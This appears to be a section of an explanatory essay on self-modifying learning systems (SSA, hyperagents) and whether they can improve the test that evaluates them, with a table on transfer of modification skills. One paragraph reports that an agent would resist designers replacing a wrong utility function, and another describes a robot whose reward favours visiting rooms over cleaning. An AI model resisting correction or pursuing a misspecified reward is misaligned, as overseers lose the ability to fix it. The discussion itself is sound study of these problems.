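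An editable test could in principle come closer to the designer's goal, but something has to guide the edit. If the system uses the old score to judge the new one, it will reject corrections that lower the old score, however justified they are. If it uses the new score, it can accept a change simply because the change scores well under the standard it introduced. Neither score contains the information about what the designer wanted that is needed to correct the test, so that information has to come from somewhere else, most obviously from a person.

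The realistic agent can edit its criterion, but that doesn't make the criterion easier for its designers to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers had specified the wrong utility function and wanted to replace it, the agent would resist, because the replacement would be a loss according to its current function. A programmer can replace SSA's test from outside, and the 1994 learner had no instruction for preventing this.

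### Better judgement under a fixed test

A fixed test also cannot improve with experience. After a billion steps, SSA compares two averages exactly as it did at the first test call, however much the learner has found out about its environment. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that any self-improving system with a fixed upper level can improve only within the limits of that level's design. Adding another level to improve the upper one only moves the limit to the new level.

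However, the learner can develop better evaluations inside the policy. An SSA learner could run a procedure that makes a change, compares the rewards before and after, and uses IncP or DecP to reverse the change if the results look bad. The procedure could also account for how much rewards vary, which SSA's test ignores. To do this, the learner must be able to read its rewards. Schmidhuber wrote in 2020 that a neural network likewise cannot learn a better way of using its errors or rewards if it has no access to them.

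The early SSA experiments offer little evidence that learners did this. Hyperagents provide a clearer example. Under a fixed evaluation, one hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that recorded each generation's score. The tracker estimated the trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five.

The hyperagents also kept notes on more than the score. In one note, they wrote that generation 55 had the best accuracy in paper review, at 63%, but was too harsh and accepted only 25% of papers. Generation 64 was slightly less accurate, at 61%, but more balanced, so they proposed combining the two approaches. In another note, they recorded that generation 66 had fallen to 52% accuracy and accepted 94% of papers, which they attributed to an overcorrection in the previous generation.

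Self-modification skills learned in this way also carried over to a new task. The researchers gave hyperagents trained on paper review and robotics 50 rounds to produce a program to grade solutions to math problems. They varied which parts of the hyperagents they transferred, and kept the part that makes modifications unchanged during these rounds.

| What they transferred | Median gain in test score |
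|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes modifications | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to features such as the tracker and the notes. Their explanation is qualitative, so it is unclear how much each feature contributed. But the result shows that a system can become much better at improving itself while the procedure that evaluates it stays the same.

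Private evaluation can't replace the fixed test. In SSA, the learner can reverse a change that the test would have kept, but it can't keep one that the test rejects. It can only make the change again, which is then tested again.

This also means private evaluation can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for every room it visits, although its owner wants clean floors. The robot learns to inspect each floor and stay until it is clean. It now visits fewer rooms per hour, so its reward rate falls and SSA undoes the change.
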